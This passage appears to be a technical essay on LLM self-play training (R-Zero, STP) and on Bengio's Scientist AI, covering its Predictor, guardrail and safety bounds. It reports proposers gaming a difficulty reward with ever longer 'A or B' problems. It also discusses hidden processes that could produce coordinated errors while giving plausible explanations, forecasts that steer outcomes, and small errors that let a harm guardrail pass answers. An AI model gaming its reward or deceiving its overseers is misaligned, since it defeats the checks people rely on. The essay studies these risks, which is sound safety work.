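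By one measure, the questions got harder. The solver from the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third's. However, ambiguous questions also lower agreement, so poor wording may explain some of the drop. The original model's scores rose and then fell over the three rounds, from 48% to 52.5% to 44%.

The questions also tend to become too similar. Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes the same tendency in STP, whose conjectures concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

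Drift takes a different form here than in wake-sleep, because the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the model. The questions still drift, and in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time a new batch arrives. Only the questions drift if a checker supplies the answers, but with voting the labels drift too, because a different solver may produce a different vote on the same problem.

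### Longer runs and gamed rewards

A checker prevents wrong labels but doesn't guarantee useful questions. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran proof training for 200 rounds in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a successor to STP. They found that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write artificially complicated statements. Eventually, over 80% of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B", and the conclusions kept getting longer. These problems had the right solve rate but didn't help the solver prove its target theorems.

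Bailey and colleagues made two changes in their system. The proposer starts from a theorem that the solver hasn't proved and writes a simpler, related one. A third role, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by $1-s$, or zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. When they removed either change, the proposer again produced problems that didn't help.

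On 3,323 problems, the system would eventually solve an estimated 7% more than ordinary reinforcement learning. This estimate comes from extending a fitted curve, though the curve changed little when some of the data was left out. The system's 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model had trained on them for 200 rounds, and the larger model had four attempts at each.

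The result depended partly on human judgment. The researchers did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. A proposer might still produce problems with flaws that nobody has noticed, especially because it keeps training while the Guide stays fixed.

They also found that if the solver settles on one approach to each problem, it succeeds either every time or never. The proposer then gets no reward for almost any question, so it can't learn which ones are better. Difficulty rewards therefore work only if the solver keeps trying different approaches.

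### Does rewarding medium difficulty stop the pull towards easy questions?

The reward helps with one sense of "easy" by steering the proposer away from questions that the solver has already solved, and the STP results show that this can matter a great deal. The reward does much less about questions that are rare or surprising for the model.

The proposer earns rewards only for questions it writes. In each round of R-Zero, it trains on at most 2,560 questions (five steps of up to 512 each). A question that the starting model would write once in a million tries will almost certainly never appear, so no reward can make it more common. Branch-pruning happens for the same reason. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, attributes the weak performance of earlier self-training methods on open-domain questions to a lack of varied data.

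The reward also doesn't depend on which questions people ask, so a bizarre puzzle gets the same reward as a useful problem with the same solve rate. Bailey and colleagues address this by starting from real unsolved problems, much as contrastive wake-sleep starts its fantasies from real images.

Using the solver's success to choose questions also makes the training data depend on the solver, which plain sleep sampling doesn't do. Suppose a proposer writes 100 questions. Sixty are clear and easy, and the solver gives the same answer nine times in ten. Thirty are clear but hard, and ten are ambiguous. On each hard or ambiguous question, half the solver's answers agree. R-Zero's filter drops the sixty easy questions, so the ambiguous share rises from 10% to 25%. The proposer also earns the full reward for an ambiguous question, since the reward is the same whether the answers disagree because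 the problem has two readings or because it is hard.

Training may make this worse. As the solver learns a skill, it becomes more consistent on new questions that require it, so those questions earn less reward. Mathematical skill doesn't help it choose a reading of a new ambiguous question, so ambiguous questions can keep earning a high reward. This would help explain the falling label accuracy, but so would the simpler fact that votes are less reliable on harder problems, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

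The filter still helps overall. Removing it lowered R-Zero's maths average by 1.7 points and its general reasoning average by 4.5. Huang and colleagues point out that it also drops questions on which hardly any answers agree, many of which are badly posed. But it lets through questions with two plausible answers.

### Other ways to reward a question

Several systems change the reward or give the proposer more guidance. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) guides the proposer with a diagnosis of the solver, but keeps R-Zero's reward, which peaks at 50% agreement. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This reward might pick out questions that one solver consistently gets wrong, but ambiguous questions could also cause disagreement. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

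Other systems extend the method to images. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a second role writes code that draws the picture, and the solver answers from the image. This resembles the graphics program that Frey and colleagues used to explain wake-sleep, because in both the description comes before the picture. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains models that use tools on images, and argues that R-Zero's reward captures "only how confused the solver is", not whether a question would teach the solver to use its tools.

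A more direct approach is to reward a training example for the improvement it causes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Its model takes in new material while awake and then sleeps in two stages. First, it transfers what its fast-changing layers have learned into new parameters in slower-changing layers. Then, in the "dreaming" stage, it generates training texts, or dreams, about the new material, with some randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system selects promising dreams and a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. A dream's reward is 1 if its copy does better on a chosen task and 0 otherwise.

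Under this reward, an ambiguous question gets no reward unless training on it helps. But each dream needs its own fine-tuning run, and someone has to supply the task that measures improvement. Behrouz and colleagues' results on learning new text categories came from the first stage alone, so they aren't evidence for dreaming. Despite the name, the method has little in common with the 1995 sleep phase beyond training on self-generated data, because its dreams don't come with hidden causes for an inference network to recover.

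### Rewards don't teach the posterior

Reinforcement learning also changes what the solver learns from a correct answer. In the illness example, 69% of patients who test positive are ill. Suppose a solver answers "ill" with probability $r$ and earns 1 when it is right. Its average reward is

$$0.69\,r + 0.31\,(1-r) = 0.31 + 0.38\,r,$$

which is highest at $r = 1$. The solver therefore learns to answer "ill" every time, while a sleep update on the same patients would settle at 0.69. Voting gives the same result, because "ill" would win the vote for nearly every positive patient and become the label. R-Zero includes a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the solver, but this only slows the change.

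The same happens in Absolute Zero's abduction tasks. A solver that always answers 3 when asked which number squares to 9 earns the full reward, even if half the examples started from −3. This is harmless for most maths and coding problems, which need only one correct answer, but it would be a serious fault in a system meant to report how likely each explanation is.

The solver could state a probability and receive as its reward the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Its best response would then be 0.69, as with the sleep update, but voted labels would still push it towards certainty. A system that needs calibrated probabilities would therefore have to change both the reward and the source of the labels. A proposer trained to earn rewards is a separate problem for a design, such as Scientist AI, that is meant to have no goals.

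## Could a Scientist AI safely train on questions it poses itself?

A Scientist AI can train on its own questions without acquiring goals, as long as nothing in the training favours a question or an answer for its effect on the world. Ensuring accuracy is harder, because the design relies on good answers to rare questions about harm, and a system that poses its own questions can easily pose too few of these.

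### From a world model to a Predictor

The proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. Bengio also co-wrote the 2014 paper on reweighted wake-sleep. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu criticise large language models for using one network both to store knowledge and to answer questions. They argue that knowledge should be compact, because a large network easily overfits limited data, but that answering questions takes a large network, because even simple knowledge can have complicated consequences. Go, for example, has only a few rules, but playing it at champion level takes a very large network. Bengio and Hu therefore want to separate a compact *world model*, which learns from data, from a large *inference machine*, which learns to give answers consistent with the world model. The inference machine can practise on as many invented questions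 as the computing budget allows, so it shouldn't overfit.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety proposal on separating a world model from an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how briefly it can be stated. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over these theories. In principle, it could "rely solely on synthetic data" from the world model, although the proposal also allows real data. The arrangement closely resembles pure wake-sleep training, in which real data affect the inference network only through the generative model.

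Proponents of a Scientist AI expect two benefits from training on self-generated questions. Real data only have to identify the right theories, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer every question directly. The world model can also generate high-risk situations that are rare in real data.

The danger is that the inference machine learns the world model's mistakes. A system that searches an overconfident model for good plans can find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. The proposed remedy is to keep all plausible theories, so that the answers reflect the disagreement between them. This works only for theories that the world model has found, and searching for them is like looking for mountains with only an altimeter. One suggestion is to start by supplying all existing human theories. That should help for the same reason that uniform guesses helped in the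 20-cluster experiment, but it can't supply a theory that nobody has thought of.

The inference machine can also influence the world model. Calculating how well a theory explains the data is a hard inference problem, so the inference machine may have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that theories that need a lot of computation for inference will then look worse than they are. For large molecules, for example, the system would come to give more weight to approximate theories from chemistry than to quantum equations that it can't solve at that scale. This is often sensible, but it creates the kind of loop that led to branch-pruning. A theory could lose weight because the network does inference on it poorly, and the network would then get less practice with it.

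In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced the inference machine with the Predictor and added the Explainer, which suggests hidden statements to consider. They describe no separate network for the world model. They treat causal theories as additional true-or-false variables, and the target is the posterior over all the variables given a fixed dataset. They don't cite the wake-sleep papers, so the comparisons with wake-sleep below are not theirs.

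### How the Predictor gets its questions

The Predictor keeps no record of earlier queries. It answers a fixed family of length-limited queries, each made up of a context and a statement, so training can't add to the family and only determines how often each query comes up. The family is enormous. With just 100 statements, each of which a context can assert, deny or leave out, there are $3^{100}$ possible contexts, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

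The training data consist of records that separate what someone claimed from what is true. One record, for example, is that a Flat Earth Society web page claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Explainer proposes hidden statements to explain the record, which must include the claim itself and might include descriptions of the group's motives. The Predictor gives probabilities for these statements and learns from how well they account for the record. This resembles a wake phase because the record is real and the system has to guess the hidden statements that explain it.

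However, the Explainer only proposes which statements to consider, and the Predictor samples whether they are true. Suppose the query is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, and the Predictor's immediate answer is 0.60. The Explainer proposes a lemma. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.8, and it gives the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.10 if it is false. Averaging over the two cases gives a new answer:

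$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78.$$

The average covers both cases, so if the Predictor's three probabilities were right, it would be right for any lemma, even an irrelevant one. An Explainer that overlooks the best lemma therefore makes the answer less accurate but doesn't rule anything out. Reweighted wake-sleep, by contrast, leaves out of the calculation any cause that the network never guesses.

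However, all three probabilities come from the network being trained. If the Predictor wrongly gave the lemma a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.525, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Training the Predictor on truth values it sampled itself wouldn't correct this, because its output would stay at 0.5 on average, as with a single-particle wake update. The correction has to come from real records or from a conflict with the Predictor's other answers.

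Questions about *interventions*, which set a variable from outside, come closest to a sleep phase. In the illness model, observing a positive test raises the probability of illness from 0.20 to 0.69. But if a clerk marks every test as positive, the mark carries no information and the probability stays at 0.20. The Predictor has to learn this difference because releasing an answer is itself an intervention, and Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to predict the effects of that release. They suggest generating practice questions from sampled causal graphs, which record what directly affects what.

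Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 90% to a graph in which illness affects the test result, and 10% to a graph in which the result affects illness, perhaps because a positive result leads to harmful treatment. If a positive result is forced, the probability of illness is 20% under the first graph and 69% under the second. The correct answer is $0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.69 \approx 0.25$. A trainer can sample a graph, force the positive result, run the graph forward and note whether the patient is ill. In the long run about 25% of these patients are ill, so a network that trains on them learns the right answer, as it would from fantasies.

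| Wake-sleep | Scientist AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | World model (2025), or the Predictor's own probabilities (2026) | In 2026, the same network supplies and answers |
| Inference network | Inference machine (2025), Predictor (2026) | It answers many kinds of question |
| Wake phase | Hidden statements that explain real records | The Explainer picks the statements and the Predictor their truth values |
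| Sleep phase | Synthetic data (2025), sampled causal graphs (2026) | Questions include interventions |

Most importantly, wake-sleep fantasies don't depend on the inference network's weights, but the Scientist AI's sampled graphs might. Bengio and colleagues don't specify where those graphs come from. If the Predictor supplies their probabilities, its errors enter its own training examples. Early samples would also be nearly meaningless, because the Predictor isn't meant to start from a pre-trained language model, so it would have to learn mostly from real records at first.

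### One right answer, but only at zero loss

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, $J$, that is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query in the family, but they give no formula for it. The requirement matters for safety because if several answers scored equally well, a system could give the one that best served some hidden purpose.

Bengio and colleagues discussed an exception in 2025, which is when the context is contradictory. Such a context has probability zero, so the answer is undefined under Bayes' rule and any output would satisfy the objective. A fantasy can't contradict the model that generated it, but a question from another source might, so a trainer would need to check those questions for contradictions.

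The objective averages a loss over the training queries. The posterior has zero loss on every query, so changing how often each one appears doesn't move the minimum, provided they all appear sometimes. The choice of questions therefore can't make a different answer correct. But no training run will reach zero loss on $10^{47}$ queries, so the choice of questions affects which errors remain when training stops.

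Bengio and colleagues deal with this through an assumption (4.13 in the paper) about the queries that people actually put to the finished system. They assume that, as training goes on, the share of these queries on which the Predictor is off by more than some tolerance goes to zero, and that the tolerance itself shrinks to zero.

From this they derive a property called *epistemic caution*, which means that the Predictor is hardly ever confident when the posterior isn't. For example, at a level of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Either failure requires an error of more than 0.05, so the assumption implies that such failures become vanishingly rare once the tolerance falls below 0.05. The derivation is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which includes no condition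 on the training queries.

One could derive the assumption from the training queries with two further conditions. Suppose the loss on each query is at least the squared error, and no query is more than $M$ times as common in use as in training. Write $Q$ for the Predictor's answer, $P$ for the posterior and $\delta$ for the tolerance. Then

$$\text{share of queries in use with } |Q - P| > \delta \;\le\; \frac{M \, J(Q)}{\delta^2}.$$

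With $M = 1{,}000$ and a tolerance of 0.05, a training loss of one in a million guarantees only that at most 40% of queries are off by more than the tolerance. A loss of one in 100 million lowers that limit to 0.4%. As with the earlier bound on the sleep loss, $M$ could be far larger than 1,000, and there is no guarantee for questions that never appear in training.

Even when the assumption holds, it limits only the share of bad answers. If one answer in a million is confidently wrong, a system that answers a billion queries gives a thousand such answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some overconfident answers will remain after any finite amount of training. They also leave out adversarial queries, where someone looking for bad answers deliberately chooses questions to find them.

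### Small probabilities of great harm

Rare questions matter most to the *guardrail*, the check that decides whether to release an answer. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability $p$ of a specified harm both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It blocks the release if the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would be higher with release than without it by at least a set threshold.

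Suppose that releasing a certain answer raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-odds rise by about 4.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 should block the answer. If the Predictor wrongly estimates one in a million whether or not the answer is released, the estimated rise is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through. The Predictor's error is only about 0.0001, which is tiny by ordinary standards but enough to defeat the guardrail. Assumption 4.13 rules out this error only once its tolerance has fallen below 0.0001.

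Under Bengio and colleagues' coverage requirement, questions of the kind the guardrail uses must make up at least a fixed share of the training queries. If that share is 10% and there are ten million training queries, a million of them concern harm, but the requirement doesn't specify how they are spread over the different ways the harm could come about. A route to the harm that accounts for one in ten million harm questions will probably never come up.

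The model can generate some of the missing questions. A trainer can choose the intervention, for example by forcing the release of a certain answer in every sampled graph. This doesn't distort the results, because an intervention gives no evidence about its causes. But a harm question also has a context, such as a long conversation, which is evidence about who is asking and why. If only one sampled conversation in a million resembles a dangerous one, forcing the release doesn't make such conversations more common.

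Breaking a harm into steps may help more. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, each with a probability of 1% once its conditions are in place. The complete disaster occurs in only one of 10,000 simulated futures, but a Predictor can learn each step's probability from much more common cases and multiply the two. The Explainer could supply the steps. Bengio and colleagues also require that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so that evidence about each step carries over. This is probably the best reason to expect useful answers about disasters that have never happened, though it depends on the Explainer proposing the right steps.

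### Errors that line up

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI could be safe without perfect answers, because the worst harms would take many wrong answers that fit together, and training is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

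They use this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Predictors with about the same training loss form a group. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$. For instance, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

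LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents this as a mathematical argument that, under clearly stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends mainly on its conditions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ directly in practice.

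A single gap in what the Predictor has learned could cause thousands of wrong judgements, all in the same direction. For example, it might never have learned that losing sleep can bring on a crisis in some users. The relevant fraction would then be the fraction of Predictors with that gap, which might be 1%. A system that trains on its own questions is prone to such gaps because it gets little practice with causes it rarely samples.

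Bengio and colleagues note in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be so rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Errors on questions that seldom come up in training are of this kind. The coverage requirement therefore matters as much to the safety argument as to accuracy, and a minimum total share seems too weak for either.

A hidden process inside the network might also deliberately produce coordinated errors while giving sensible explanations for its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the hidden statements, which people can inspect, or need many errors that increase the loss. They concede that some of a network's internal knowledge may never be expressed in words. The argument about loss again holds only for errors on questions that training covers.

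Even if $C$ is not small, the system's risk approaches the risk of using the posterior behind the guardrail as the Predictor approaches the posterior. But that risk must also be acceptable, and the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds would be almost 150 times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption that developers must check.

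### What would give the system a goal?

A system can acquire goals if its training rewards it for the effects of its answers. Consequence-invariant training excludes such rewards from the objective, from the rule that updates the weights and from the choice of which trained version to keep. The Predictor still learns to predict consequences. If it forecasts a bank failure, for example, training can penalise the forecast for differing from the posterior but not for causing a panic.

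The formal version of the rule relies on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely beforehand and nothing in the past distinguishes them, training must treat a Predictor the same way as its mirror image, in which the two futures are swapped. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a chance of a rightward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A perfectly accurate Predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting that rightward steps are more likely below 5 and leftward steps are more likely above it.

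Swapping left and right turns this Predictor into one that steers to −5. A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry rule has to be its own mirror image, so it can't steer to 5 or −5. It could still steer to 0, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because 0 is its own mirror image. They also apply the rule to the training process, not to each Predictor along the way, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. Training that treats 5 and −5 alike doesn't push towards either, but it could still produce a Predictor that steers to one of them by accident. The bound $C \times R$ is meant to limit such accidents.

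When several forecasts would come true, the *scaffold*, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, chooses between them. It follows explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest probability of harm. The whole system then chooses based on consequences, but the choice is visible and is never used to train the Predictor.

### Keeping questions about the future from rewriting the past

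Invented questions could also distort what the system concludes from its data. Suppose past records give a 70% probability that a bank is sound, in which case it has a 5% chance of failing next year, and a 30% probability that it is weak, in which case the chance is 40%. The right forecast is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.155.$$

If the Predictor gives 0.30 instead, its answers conflict. Training could remove the conflict by lowering the forecast to 0.155. It could also lower the probability that the bank is sound from 0.70 to about 0.29, which would make the forecast of 0.30 consistent with its other answers. That would change a conclusion about the past without new evidence.

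Bengio and colleagues suggest preventing this with a *stop-gradient*, which lets one part of a calculation use a number but blocks training from changing it. They split the objective in two:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $Q_{\text{past}}$ covers the Predictor's answers about the data and their causes, $Q_{\text{future}}$ covers its answers about what comes later, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. In the example, only the forecast can change.

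Wake-sleep is similarly one-way, since fantasies never update the generative model. But it keeps its generative and recognition weights separate, while a single Predictor would probably use many of the same weights for past and future questions. Lowering the forecast would then shift its answers about the past slightly, even with the stop-gradient in place. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't yet analysed whether the split satisfies their formal symmetry rule.

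### Who should write the questions?

Sampling questions from the model leaves the least room for goals, because it uses no reward and a question's frequency depends only on its probability. The coverage requirement also means that training must include questions about interchangeable futures equally often. If two firms have the same chance of winning a contract, for example, training shouldn't include more questions about a world in which the first firm wins. Samples from the exact posterior meet this condition because the posterior has the required symmetry, as Bengio and colleagues prove, but samples from a half-trained Predictor may not. The main drawback of sampling is that it neglects rare questions.

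A learned Explainer adds a trained component, but its role is limited because it proposes hidden statements for a given query and doesn't choose the query. Its safety depends largely on how it learns. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a GFlowNet rewarded for finding short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer. This reward doesn't depend on events in the world, so it wouldn't create a preference about them. It could still favour statements that make an answer look settled over ones that reveal a reason for doubt. Requiring the Explainer to include certain statements, such as those about the truth of any claim in the record, gives some protection.

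A proposer that earns rewards for useful questions could find the Predictor's weak spots much faster. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, noting that GFlowNet methods let a trainer concentrate on cases where the current approximation is poor. Whether such a proposer would reintroduce goals depends on how "useful" is defined. Rewarding questions that led to popular answers, or to accurate forecasts after release, would break the rule against rewarding consequences, but rewarding questions that expose contradictions between the Predictor's current answers wouldn't, because a computer can calculate that reward within the training run.

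Bengio and colleagues say that if a learned component selects which tools to call, it should define success as improving $J$. That definition wouldn't work for a proposer that also controls which questions $J$ averages over. Suppose half the training questions have a loss of 0.02 and the other half 0.10, so the average is 0.06. The proposer could cut the average to 0.02 by dropping the harder half, without the Predictor learning anything. The reward would have to use a fixed set of questions that the proposer doesn't control.

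A proposer could also learn to exploit a reward within the training run, as the one that wrote ever longer "A or B" statements did. This could leave important questions unasked, even though it isn't a goal about the outside world. It would also change how training moves through the space of Predictors, and therefore $C$, which nobody has estimated. A fixed mixture of questions looks like a safer place to start. Most would be sampled from the model, and a set share would be written around harms that people have listed in advance, along with their mirror images where these exist. Testers could then use a rewarded proposer to search for failures in the finished Predictor, without letting it choose the training questions.

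### Can a system without goals do science?

A Scientist AI can't replace experiments with questions it poses itself, because fantasies sampled from a model can't correct that model. An obvious objection to Scientist AI is therefore that a useful scientist has to gather information, run experiments and use tools, all of which looks like pursuing goals.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or human researchers can take the actions while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. The system may call a tool if this reduces the error on the current query. The tool's result enters the Predictor's context and doesn't train it to influence the world through its tool calls. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also argued that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, without training an agent by reinforcement learning. For example, if two theories predict different outcomes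 for one experiment and the same outcome for another, the first experiment is more informative, and comparing the predictions is enough to choose it.

The reply shows that the Predictor itself needn't act, but the complete system may still be an agent. Bengio and colleagues say so, and leave the safety of such systems to future work. Repeated training is also a problem, because they allow observations made after release to be added, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for the next training run. The data are fixed within each run, so the rule holds there. But if a developer keeps whichever design led to the results it liked best, the developer is again selecting by consequences, this time outside the training run. Their rule forbids choosing between trained versions in this way, but enforcing it depends on how the organisation behaves, and commercial developers would be under pressure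 to break it.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the 2026 paper and leave empirical tests of the data format, epistemic caution and the assumptions about language to future work. The components have been studied for longer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that earlier studies had used GFlowNets to sample causal models from an approximate posterior, but only for specialised theories short enough for a small network to generate.

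LawZero now has considerable money for larger trials. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports a further C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. The article describes plans and gives no test results.

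Some tests could start before anyone builds a full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and data format. This could provide evidence on safety and accuracy, even though the final Predictor wouldn't start from such a model. They also propose training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, especially if the search used the same kinds of questions as the training.
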